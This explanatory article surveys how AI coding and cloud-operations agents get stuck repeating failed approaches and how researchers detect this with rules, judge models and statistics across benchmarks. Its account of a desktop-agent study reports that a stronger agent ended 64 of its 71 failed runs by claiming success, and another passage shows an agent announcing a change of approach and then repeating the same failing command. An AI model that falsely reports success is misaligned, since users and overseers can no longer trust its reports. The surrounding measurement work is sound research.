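# How AI coding and cloud-operations agents persist with failed approaches, and how it is measured

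## What persistence looks like in an agent's log

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by running commands, reading the output and choosing the next command. Cloud-operations agents work on outages in the same way. They query a system's logs and metrics to find the original fault, which engineers call root cause analysis, and sometimes try to repair it. Persistence means continuing with an approach after the log of the run already contains evidence that it is failing. For example, either kind of agent may resend a failing command unchanged, keep editing a part that was never broken, or continue as though a test had passed when the output shows a failure. Researchers have looked for persistence in agents' logs since 2024. Their main difficulty is that good troubleshooting also involves repetition, such as rerunning the same test after every edit or checking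 a restarting server until it responds.

### How an agent runs

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) includes an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first runs the test suite, which returns three failures. It then opens the source file and the test file. On the third turn it edits the source and reruns the suite, and all the tests pass. On the fourth turn it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the run.

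*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex handles a tool call. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the extended prompt. An error message from an early command is therefore normally still in the prompt when the model chooses a later command.

The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, manages the log and controls when a run stops. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that seven rely mainly on a plain cycle of thought, tool call and observation. The cycle ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the budget runs out. Neither condition depends on whether the run is making progress, so an agent can spend its whole budget on one failed approach unless a developer adds a rule to prevent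 this.

Scaffolds also control how much of the history the model sees. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scaffold that shrinks every tool output older than the last five to a single line. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18% of a 300-task test set, compared with 15% when the model kept the full history. Newer scaffolds wait until the conversation nears the model's maximum input length, then replace the older part with a summary. This makes logs harder to interpret, because the full log can contain an error message that the model could no longer see when it repeated the mistake.

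### What the log records

Researchers call the full log of one run a trajectory. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write it as a sequence of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here tᵢ is the thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language; aᵢ is the action, such as an edit or a test run; and rᵢ is the result the tool returns. Each triple is one step. In Anthropic's example, a₁ is the command that runs the tests and r₁ is the report of three failures. The third turn contains two steps, an edit and a second test run.

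Real logs are not always this complete. Bolin shows that Codex keeps the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block, so a person reading the log can see only the summary of tᵢ. This hardly affects spotting a repeated command, but it makes it much harder to tell what the agent believed.

### Where the logs come from

Most of the logs come from benchmarks, three of which recur. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each built from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and submits a patch. The patch passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that already passed. The agent never sees these tests. The resolve rate is the share of tasks with a passing patch.

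OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. OpenAI found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, and signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. Some runs that count as failures therefore ended with a correct patch, which makes comparisons between failed and successful runs less reliable. Endless loops seem uncommon on SWE-bench Verified with recent models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up capped at two million uncached tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and reports that models have reached the limits only in pathological cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

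Terminal-Bench tests command-line work such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated container, tests and a reference solution. Only the final state of the container counts towards the score. A later, harder version has 66 tasks.

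*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on outages in Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines. The benchmark installs a demonstration web shop in a working cluster, breaks something in it and lets the monitoring tools raise an alert. The agent must name the fault and, in repair tasks, clear the alert. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* uses stored snapshots of incidents instead of a live cluster. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on it in late 2026, at 56.2%.

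### Three forms of persistence

The simplest form of persistence is repeating a failing command. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) includes a Terminal-Bench run in which a Gemini-based agent had to create a shared directory, /srv/shared, for a research group. Its first command used `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator's rights, and failed with the error `sudo: not found`. The next three commands also used `sudo` and failed with the same error. The fourth command was identical to the third, although in the thought just before it the agent had said it would try without `sudo`.

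It is harder to spot when an agent continues despite tool output that contradicts its assumption, as happens later in the same run. The second command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. A shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeded, so the error about `sudo` implies that the directory now existed. The agent next thought that it lacked permission to create that directory, and it moved its work elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues label this run "false premise", because the agent mistook a missing program for a missing permission. A reader who noticed the `&&` might have chosen their separate label "ignored signal", which is for an agent that continues despite evidence against its assumption. Bouzenia and Pradel give a more obvious example, in which the agent thinks the bug is fixed after receiving an error output.

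In the remaining form, the agent keeps repairing one supposed cause. In one ITBench scenario, for example, a service's cache grows exponentially and uses up memory. An agent that blames the service's memory limit might raise it, see the service recover and then crash again, and raise the limit further. Each command would be different, and each repair would work for a while. In another ITBench scenario, the injected fault is a memory limit set too low, and the same first command would fix it.

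A program can find exact repeats by checking whether an earlier step j has aⱼ = aᵢ and rⱼ = rᵢ. Rules can also find some repetition when the text differs. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes a GPT-4 agent that found the right file and then edited it many times, producing 28 syntax errors in a run of 36 actions. Searching for the name of the error finds this pattern even though the edits differ. TraceProbe, the tool in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), similarly converts each raw command into a standard action type and labels its observable effect.

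None of this is enough for the memory-limit case. A labeller has to work out from the agent's thoughts which cause it was assuming, know the true fault, and decide when the crashes should have led the agent to drop that assumption. The last decision can be hard. In another run that Zhao and colleagues print, an agent tried at step 2 to enter a code repository. The command failed without any message, and the agent went on to build a whole website in the wrong directory. They place the first observable sign of failure at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that it was not in a repository. If that is right, the steps in between were mistaken but not persistent, because the log held no evidence against them. But at step 6 the agent had run the command that creates a git branch and received no output. Git normally confirms a new branch with a message, so an experienced developer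 might count the missing message as evidence that something was wrong.

### Retrying, polling and giving up

In Anthropic's example, the agent runs the same test command twice but isn't stuck, because it made an edit after the first run and used the second to check it. Bouzenia and Pradel label it as repetition when an agent runs a test several times without changing the code. Even that can be sensible, because some tests fail at random and a second run can show whether this happened.

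Researchers distinguish a loop from a retry by whether the agent is making progress. *Wink* (2026), which draws on hundreds of coding runs that users had marked with a dislike, defines an infinite loop as a cycle of repeated actions or reasoning with little or no progress on the task. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a system for cutting the cost of coding agents, uses a second model to judge whether an agent is stuck and instructs it to count changing failures, a narrowing problem and new hypotheses as progress. Ten failing test runs with ten different errors may therefore be a repair that is going well. The system also instructs the judge to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, which will reduce wrongful interruptions but let some real loops continue.

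Agents also repeat themselves when they poll, running the same query until the result changes. Jha and colleagues explain formally why this can make sense. The cluster's state updates at every step, sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), and the agent sees only part of it, oₜ = h(sₜ). After a restart, a query can correctly return "not ready" four times and "ready" the fifth. Two identical log lines can therefore reflect competent work on live ITBench, but on the offline version the repeated query is wasted because a stored snapshot of an incident doesn't change.

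The opposite error is to stop too soon. An agent that quits after its first error message would score perfectly on any measure of repetition. Zhao and colleagues label failed runs "gives up immediately" when they end soon after the point from which the agent did not recover. They warn that "unrecoverable" means only that they did not observe a recovery. Once an agent stops, there is nothing more to observe, so the log cannot show whether a few more attempts would have saved the run.

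### The measures

Studies of persistence report a few statistics, most of which can be illustrated with one invented data set of 200 runs. The agent repeats a failing command in 40 runs, and 30 of those runs fail. Of the other 160 runs, 80 fail.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of runs that contain the behaviour | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Risk difference | Failure rate with the behaviour minus the rate without it | 75% − 50% = 25 percentage points |
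| Relative risk | The first failure rate divided by the second | 75% ÷ 50% = 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | Failures per success with the behaviour, divided by failures per success without it | (30 ÷ 10) ÷ (80 ÷ 80) = 3 |
| Precision | Share of a detector's alarms that are right | 30 right out of 50 alarms = 60% |
| Recall | Share of the real cases that the detector catches | 30 of the 40 cases = 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would give | (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69 |

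In this example, an odds ratio of 3 means that repetitive runs fail one and a half times as often as other runs, not three times as often. The odds ratio and the ratio of failure rates differ widely when failure is common, as it often is on hard benchmarks.

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two people each mark 20% of the runs as persistent, they might agree on 90% of all runs, but they would agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) even if they marked runs at random. A labeller who never marked any run would agree with a colleague who marked 20% of them on 80% of the runs, and their kappa would be zero.

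Even a strong link between a behaviour and failure may exist only because the behaviour is more common on harder tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and fails 20% of the easy and 80% of the hard whether or not it repeats itself. If it repeats itself on 10 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones, 50 of its 70 repetitive runs fail (71%), against 50 of the other 130 (38%). The relative risk is almost 1.9, even though repetition did no harm. Run length can also distort the comparison, because a successful run stops when the work is done, while a failing one often continues until the budget runs out and so has more steps in which to repeat something.

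Mehtiyev and Assunção ran into this problem with run length in a study of 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. When they compared different agents on the same task, failed runs were shorter than successful ones, the reverse of the familiar finding. Their comparison controls for task difficulty but not for differences between agents, since a weaker model may behave differently and also fail more often for unrelated reasons.

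## Rules that find repetition in a log

The easiest way to look for persistence is to run a program over the logs. It can check thousands of runs in minutes and applies the same rule every time, but someone first has to decide when two steps count as the same. Some rules require the same call and the same result, some require only the same call, and others compare only the agent's reasoning, not its actions.

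An invented log helps show the differences. A web shop's checkout service won't start because its settings contain an old database password. The agent has three tools: `restart`, `status`, and `set`, which changes one of the service's settings and then restarts the service. Every failed start returns the error "login rejected".

| Step | Thought | Call | Result | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
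| 1 | Restart the checkout service. | `restart checkout` | login rejected | |
| 2 | Restart the checkout service again. | `restart checkout` | login rejected | exact repeat, similar thoughts |
| 3 | Restart the checkout service again. | `restart checkout` | login rejected | exact repeat, three in a row, similar thoughts |
| 4 | The database may be down. Restart it. | `restart database` | restarted | |
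| 5 | Wait until the database is ready. | `status database` | starting | |
| 6 | Wait until the database is ready. | `status database` | starting | exact repeat, similar thoughts |
| 7 | Wait until the database is ready. | `status database` | ready | three in a row, similar thoughts |
| 8 | Checkout may need more memory. | `set memory=2G` | login rejected | |
| 9 | A longer timeout may help. | `set timeout=60` | login rejected | |
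| 10 | The port may be wrong. | `set port=8081` | login rejected | |
| 11 | It may need even more memory. | `set memory=4G` | login rejected | |
| 12 | The timeout may still be too short. | `set timeout=120` | login rejected | sequence (tool names only) |

The database restart at step 4 is a fair guess, and the polling after it is just waiting. Steps 8 to 12 are the worst part of the run. By then the agent has learned that the database is up, so a rejected login suggests the password is wrong. But the agent changes the memory, the timeout and the port, and gets the same error each time.

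### Exact repeats

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use the strictest match. They give each step a signature made of the call and its result:

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), rₜ)

Here aₜ is the call at step t, rₜ is the result, and κ normalises the call so that differences in formatting don't count. A step is a repeat if its signature occurred earlier in the run:

sₜ = 1 if xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t, and sₜ = 0 otherwise.

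A looping run has at least one repeat, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop. In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. The agent ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so it received the same coordinates each time. The second and third searches have sₜ = 1.

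In the checkout log, the rule flags steps 2, 3 and 6 (sₜ = 1). It does not flag step 7 because the result changed from "starting" to "ready". If a person marked steps 2, 3 and 9 to 12 as persistent, the rule would have a precision of 67% (two of the three flagged steps) and a recall of 33% (two of the six marked steps).

The rule requires a strict match, but it is easy to trigger because the earlier step can be anywhere in the run. A run counts as looping if the agent opens a file at step 5 and again at step 60, even if the scaffold removed the file's text from the prompt in between.

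Chen and colleagues describe a repeat as a step that adds no new information. That is true of the grid search, but when an agent reruns a test after an edit, even an identical failure shows that the edit didn't help. Suppose that `set` only changed the setting, and the agent had to send `restart checkout` separately after each change. The rule would count all those restarts as repeats and fire throughout the agent's wrong fixes. It would fire just as often on a good engineer who ruled out four plausible causes before finding the right one.

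Runs with exact repeats fail more often. Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six Qwen3 and Gemini models on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that take many tool calls, using a scaffold that summarised the older history. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs, a relative risk of about 1.8. The comparison doesn't control for task difficulty.

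The rule also depends on how a developer cleans up the results. If a command prints the time or its process number, two otherwise identical results never match. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands. To reduce such mismatches, its loop check ignores a command's duration, process number, session number and working directory, according to the documentation page *Tool-loop detection*.

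### Identical calls in a row

A rule that counts only consecutive repeats excludes most chance repeats. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a joint test by government AI institutes. They flagged an agent if it called the same tool with exactly the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. The rule doesn't depend on the results of the calls, so in the checkout log it fires both at step 3, where the third restart fails, and at step 7, when the database reports that it is ready.

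OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a built-in stuck detector that does compare results. It is on by default and checks the log after the user's last message for five patterns. The current guide lists these thresholds:

| Pattern | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 |
| Same action, an error each time | 3 |
| Messages from the agent with no user input or progress between them | 3 |
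| Two action-result pairs that alternate | 6 |
| Repeated errors about the size of the prompt | not given |

According to the OpenHands programming reference, developers can change the first four numbers. The detector reads only a limited number of recent events. "Stuck" is one of the states in which a run can end.

The detector would flag nothing in the checkout log. The three failed restarts seem to meet the threshold for errors, but OpenHands compares actions by tool, content and thought. The thought at step 2 contains the word "again" and the thought at step 1 doesn't, so the two actions count as different. An agent that rephrases its reasoning slightly each time can therefore repeat the same failing command undetected until its budget runs out.

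An older version of the OpenHands code applied its threshold of three to results that the scaffold had classed as errors and to a few Python syntax errors. A shell command that ran and failed counted as ordinary output, so it needed four repeats. The code also compared command results by the command and its exit code, which shows whether the command succeeded, and ignored the output text. If a status query returned "starting" three times and then "ready", the code would have classed the agent as stuck, because all four queries had the same exit code. According to the current guide, the detector compares the content of the results, which avoids this false alarm. The two versions may also differ on alternating actions. The guide mentions six cycles, while the older code looked for three (A-B-A-B-A-B).

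The guide demonstrates the detector on an agent told to run the same `ls` command five times. The detector flags the repetition after the fourth run, as designed, even though the agent was doing exactly what the user had asked.

Developers can reduce such alarms by treating waiting separately. OpenClaw has a detector for known polling calls. Its loop rules are off unless the user enables them, and their default settings warn at 10 repeats and block at 20. Most legitimate waiting will finish before the block, but a stuck agent can also waste many calls by then. The documentation recommends the rules for smaller models and says flagship models rarely need them.

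### Recurring sequences

An agent can also repeat a longer cycle, taking several different actions before it returns to the same dead end. A rule can find this by looking for repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n successive actions. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tried such a rule on an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, six of them after reaching the limit of 100 steps. The researchers read those six runs and judged four to be loops. In three, the agent reopened the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps and tried menus, macros and scripts in turn. In the fourth, it typed the same piece of code into a console five times. In the other two runs, the agent was still making varied progress when it ran out of steps.

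Kumar and colleagues' rule flags a run if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times, the occurrences span more than 40 steps, and at most 8 of the last 20 actions are new. The span condition excludes short bursts of repetition, and the last condition excludes runs in which the agent has since turned to new actions. The rule matched the researchers' own reading on 12 of 15 long runs. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the agreement is wide, from about 55% to 93%. They don't say whether they chose the thresholds using these same 15 runs, which would inflate the agreement.

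The rule raised false alarms on legitimately repetitive work, such as formatting the cells of a table one at a time. It also missed agents that tried one wrong approach after another, because they never repeated a sequence of actions.

The checkout log has the same gap. It is too short for the 40-step condition, but the core of the rule, three occurrences of the same three-action sequence, can still be checked. If an action includes its arguments, the rule never fires, because `set memory=2G` and `set timeout=60` are different actions. If only the tool names count, the sequence `set`, `set`, `set` occurs at steps 8 to 10, 9 to 11 and 10 to 12, and the rule fires at step 12. So coarser units, such as TraceProbe's standard action types, can catch some rotation among wrong fixes. But with coarser units, the rule would also fire on an agent that edits five files in a row because the user asked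 for a change in each.

### Similar reasoning

Other rules compare what the agent writes before it acts. Seah and colleagues flagged a run if two successive reasoning texts had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. This is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of items that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

When the items are words, steps 1 and 2 of the checkout log share four words out of five, or 80%, so the rule fires. It fires again at step 3, where the thought is identical, and at steps 6 and 7, where the agent is only waiting. It does not fire on the wrong fixes, because the agent describes each new guess in new words, and no two successive thoughts from step 8 onwards are more than 11% similar.

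The measure is also less sensitive to small changes in long texts. If an agent replaces one word in a thought of five different words, the two versions share four words out of six, or 67%, which is below the threshold. With 40 different words and one replacement, they share 39 out of 41, or 95%. An agent that restates the task at length before every action can therefore trigger the rule even when the actions differ. This seems to happen in practice. On its user forum, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, calls false loop alarms a known issue and links to a report of one in which the model had written repetitive reasoning before different tool calls.

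A program can also search the agent's reasoning for phrases that suggest it is stuck. Kumar and colleagues wrote sixteen search patterns for phrases such as "different approach", "not working" and "going in circles". At least one pattern matched in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Failed runs had 25.6 matches on average and successful runs had 3.5. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long, but they still had roughly three times as many matches per step.

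They also recorded a "say-do gap" when the agent announced a change of approach and then repeated one of its last three actions. The run in which an agent said it would try without `sudo` and then sent the same `sudo` command again is an example, though a program would detect it only if the agent's wording matched one of the patterns. The say-do gap is a closer measure of persistence than similarity is, because the agent has acknowledged the problem. It can't detect persistence in an agent that never notices the problem.

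### Two rules in the government institutes' test

The joint test, published in January 2026, shows how much the choice of rule can change the result. Teams from the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, which they call Model E and Model F, on security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent had to find a hidden string, for example by decoding a file. The puzzles came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, a benchmark of 79 tasks that proved much easier. In the baseline runs, each model attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the share of attempts in which each rule fired.

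| Rule | Model F | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Same call on three or more consecutive turns | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| Successive reasoning texts more than 75% similar | 3.6% | 55.3% |

Under both rules, Model E is more repetitive than Model F, by a factor of about 2 for calls and 15 for reasoning. Model F repeated its calls more often than its reasoning, and Model E did the reverse. A researcher who used only the rule for calls would conclude that both models have a moderate looping problem. Under the rule for reasoning alone, Model F would seem to have almost no problem.

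Seah and colleagues attribute Model E's repeated calls to repeated thoughts. This fits some of the runs, but one often occurred without the other. In at least 26.4% of Model E's attempts, the reasoning was nearly identical on successive turns but the agent never made three identical calls in a row. In at least 8.8% of Model F's attempts, the agent made three identical calls in a row without nearly identical reasoning on successive turns. The rules also have different thresholds, since the reasoning rule requires only two similar texts and the call rule requires three identical calls.

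Run length probably explains part of the gap between the models. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, compared with 19% for Model F. Model F had a tool for giving up and abandoned about 40% of its failed runs. Both rules count an attempt if the pattern appears even once, which makes longer runs more likely to be counted, so alarms per hundred steps would have been a fairer comparison.

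The examples in the report also raise doubts about what the rules caught. In the example for repeated calls, an agent typed `HEAD NORTH` three times. If this was a text game in which each command moves the player one square, the agent just walked three squares, but a reader can't tell without the results. In the example for repeated reasoning, Model E repeated itself while trying to stop. On two successive turns, it wrote that it was giving up because the system didn't respond, and it called the tool for giving up both times.

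The institutes also counted redundant tool messages by subtracting the number of distinct messages from the total. The checkout log has 12 calls, 8 of them distinct, so 4 are redundant. On Intercode, Model E's average scores were much lower on the tasks where it made many redundant calls. But when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15, the number of distinct tool messages rose by about 142% and the average score fell by about 39%. A low redundancy count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is trying better approaches.

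### Asking a judge model

A judge model can take meaning into account. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, wanted a small model to do most of the work on a desktop and a larger one to take over when it got stuck. To find the stuck steps, they cut the small model's runs into short overlapping windows:

wₜ = {(reasoning, action) at steps t − K + 1 to t}

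The researchers ran a stronger model several times to label each window as stuck or not stuck. They kept the labels on which the runs largely agreed and trained a small text classifier on them. The classifier scores the latest window at every step, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as stuck.

The windows contain the agent's reasoning and actions but not the results. Given the checkout log in this format, a good judge would probably flag the repeated restarts and accept the polling, because the agent writes in its reasoning that it is waiting. Steps 8 to 12 would look like a sensible series of different attempts, since the window leaves out the repeated error. If the results were included, the judge could notice that every fix had failed with the same login error.

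Keeping only high-agreement labels makes the training data cleaner but removes the borderline cases, many of which are likely to be retries that may or may not have been reasonable. Those cases matter most for measuring persistence, and a classifier that does well on the remaining windows can still be unreliable on them.

A model used to detect loops can also misjudge repetition when its prompt omits the user's request. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, uses a simple rule to catch identical calls and a model to check longer runs for subtler loops. SandyTao520 (2026) reports in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives* that the model was flagging legitimate batch work, such as adding headers to many files. The prompt included only the recent turns, so nothing in it showed that the user wanted the same edit in every file. The change adds the user's request to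 the prompt and instructs the model to compare file paths, line numbers and content. It also moves the model's first check from turn 30 to turn 40. The description doesn't give the false-positive rate before or after the change.

In the joint test, Seah and colleagues also had a judge model scan the Intercode runs for repetitive actions and for fixation on one approach. It found both much more often on hard tasks (those where agents succeeded less than half the time). But it also found internet access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones, so some of the apparent fixation may have been agents retrying a connection that the test environment had blocked. The researchers warn that the scan produces both false alarms and misses.

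### What text matching can and cannot detect

Rules that match text are dependable only for finding an agent that keeps sending the same call and getting the same result. Such repetition seems to play a larger part in the failures of weaker agents. Kumar and colleagues ran a small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and a stronger agent, built on Qwen3.7-plus, on the same 361 desktop tasks. They tested how well various signals separated failures from successes using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance). For the small model, repeated actions reached 0.746 and identical successive thoughts 0.740. For the stronger agent, the repetition signals dropped out of the top group, and the best single signal was the number of tokens the agent had written, at about 0.80.

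That figure is also a useful baseline for any loop detector. If counting tokens predicts failure as well as an elaborate rule does, the rule may only be measuring run length. Some failed runs also contain no repetition. The stronger agent ended 64 of its 71 failed runs by claiming success, and the monitor that Kumar and colleagues built did worst on runs that ended quickly and quietly.

Text matching can't establish whether a repeat was reasonable, because that depends on what the user asked for and on whether anything changed between the two calls. It also misses cases where several different commands rest on the same mistaken idea. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a practical loop detector needs a signal of progress, such as a completed milestone or a change in the files. In the checkout log, the simplest such signal is the error message. A rule based only on the same error appearing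 three times in a row would fire at step 3 and again at step 10, in the middle of the wrong fixes, and would not fire on the polling. But it would also fire on an agent working carefully through the likely causes of a hard bug, where every attempt but the last ends in the same error.

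## Counts across thousands of coding runs

Researchers have applied fixed rules to thousands of coding runs to check whether the patterns those rules detect are more common in failed runs. The 2024 SWE-agent paper reported an early count of this kind. SWE-agent's editor rejected any edit that would introduce an error such as bad syntax, which made failed edits easy to find. With GPT-4 Turbo, 1,185 of 2,294 runs contained at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection and kept falling with further rejections.

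Those figures could look much the same whether or not the agent gets stuck on its own mistakes. Easy edits go through on the first or second attempt, so the ones that have failed three times are mostly hard ones. The definition of recovery also undercounts recoveries by an agent that changes course. A run of failed edits counted as a recovery only if a successful edit came directly after it, so an agent that stopped to reread the file after two rejections counted as not having recovered.

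### Four patterns in 2,500 runs

*What Resolve Rate Hides* covers more recent models. The researchers ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once in each of five set-ups: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and the open-source scaffold OpenCode with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. They kept the runs that timed out or produced no patch. Their tool, TraceProbe, classified each step as one of nine action types and applied its rules to the resulting sequence. Four of the rules concern repetition.

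| Pattern | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no file write and no test or other validation command between them |
| Re-read churn | At least 3 reads of the same file within 10 actions, with no write to that file in between |
| Tool oscillation | At least 2 cycles on one file in which the agent reads it, makes an edit that fails or that a later edit overwrites, and reads it again |
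| Redundant search | The same search query recurs at least twice within 10 actions |

An agent can meet the rule for a search loop without repeating anything, for example by reading ten different files to learn how a module works. Tool oscillation includes cases where an agent writes a rough fix, rereads the file and improves the fix, although its name suggests something closer to persistence.

Of the 2,500 runs, 1,815 (72.6%) ended with a passing patch. The failure rates in the next table follow from that total and the published shares.

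| Pattern | Share of resolved runs | Share of failed runs | Failure rate with the pattern | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search loop | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% | 22% |
| Re-read churn | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% | 24% |
| Tool oscillation | 5.0% | 8.8% | 40% | 27% |
| Redundant search | 9.6% | 11.4% | 31% | 27% |

The researchers summarise the link with outcome in one number per pattern. For search loops it is 0.55, which is an odds ratio:

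(41.1 ÷ 58.9) ÷ (56.1 ÷ 43.9) = 0.698 ÷ 1.278 ≈ 0.55

The odds ratio is the odds of finding a search loop in a resolved run divided by the odds of finding one in a failed run, so a value below 1 means that search loops are more common in failures. Its inverse, about 1.8, is the number of failures per success in runs with a search loop divided by the same number in runs without one. The relative risk is lower, at about 1.5, because the failure rate rises from 22% without a search loop to 34% with one.

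If the search-loop rule were used to flag failing runs, its precision would be 34% and its recall 56%. Stopping every run with a search loop would have ended about 384 failing runs and about 746 successful ones. The rule is more useful for choosing which logs to read first, or for noticing that an agent's behavior has changed after an update.

Redundant search is the closest of the four to an exact repeat, and it has the weakest link with failure. Its gap of 4 percentage points is much smaller than the 26 points between looping and loop-free runs on CodeGym, though that study used different models and tasks and a broader rule for what counts as looping. Repeating a search takes little compute and is often harmless. The earlier result may no longer be in the agent's prompt, or the agent may be checking that it has renamed every use of a function.

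### How much of the gap is task difficulty

SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each fix would take a person. Both failure and search loops become more common as the estimated time increases.

| Estimated time for a person | Runs | Failure rate | Share with a search loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes (easy) | 970 | 15.4% | 34.2% |
| 15 to 60 minutes (medium) | 1,305 | 30.7% | 49.5% |
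| Over an hour (hard) | 225 | 60.4% | 67.6% |

Harder tasks would therefore produce a link between search loops and failure even if the loops did no harm. If runs with and without a search loop failed equally often within each difficulty band in the table, about 30% of runs with a loop would still fail, compared with about 25% of runs without one. This is because more of the runs with loops come from the harder bands. The difference accounts for 5 of the 12 percentage points between the actual failure rates. By the same calculation, difficulty accounts for about half of the gap for re-read churn and tool oscillation, and for more than half of the small gap for redundant search.

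Three bands are a crude measure of difficulty. Some tasks in the middle band are much harder than others, so a finer measure would probably account for more of the gap. The rest could also reflect differences between the five set-ups. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive rather than causal, and note that several of the signals weaken when they compare runs on the same task.

The researchers had chosen several of the thresholds on SWE-bench Verified, so they also applied the rules unchanged to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Each of the five set-ups attempted 266 Python tasks, for a total of 1,330 runs. Search loops appeared in 65.0% of these runs and remained more common in failures, with an odds ratio of 0.64. The odds ratio for re-read churn rose from 0.64 to 0.84, indicating a weaker link with failure. The other two patterns changed direction and were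 more common in successful runs, with odds ratios of 1.34 for tool oscillation and 1.19 for redundant search. A developer who treated tool oscillation as a warning sign based on the first benchmark would have been misled on the second, although it occurred in only about 64 of the Pro runs, so chance may explain its reversal.

The scaffold also changes the counts. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Code and OpenCode had similar resolve rates with the same model, Opus 4.6, but re-read churn appeared in 43.6% of the OpenCode runs and 16.9% of the Claude Code runs. One possible reason is that scaffolds differ in how much of a file they return at once, and an agent that receives a file in pieces has to read it several times.

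### Run length

Steps are even easier to count than repeated actions. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the failed and successful runs of three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench, counting each thought, action and result as a separate event. Failed runs were longer in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The largest gap was for OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 events and failed runs 99. Failed runs also varied twice as much in length, with some ending quickly and others running long.

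Some of those long failures do show persistence. In one task, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, gave the wrong answer when dividing polynomials. The agent Prometheus attributed the error to the handling of symbols and changed that code. This caused recursion errors, and it repeatedly added code to fix them without reconsidering its first idea. OpenHands made a similar mistake and patched a series of increasingly unrelated errors. Its own tests eventually gave the output it expected, but the patch failed the benchmark's test. A rule that detects repeated errors would probably have missed much of this, because the error messages kept changing.

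Majgaonkar and colleagues do not control for task difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção were able to, because nearly all of their 19 agents had attempted the same 500 tasks. They made two comparisons:

- **Within each agent.** They compared an agent's failed runs with its successful ones across all tasks. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by between 14.0% and 111.9%.
- **Within each task.** They took the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and compared the two groups of runs on each task. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks.

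Both results can hold even when no agent gets stuck. In an invented example, a quick agent takes 10 steps on an easy task, 20 on a hard one and 30 on a very hard one, while a thorough agent takes 20, 40 and 60. The quick agent solves only the easy task, and the thorough agent solves the easy and hard ones. Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful runs. But on the hard task, the only one that just one agent solves, the successful run takes 40 steps and the failed run takes 20.

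Neither comparison isolates the effect of a long run. To isolate it, researchers would need to run one agent many times on the same task and compare its failed runs with its successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task.

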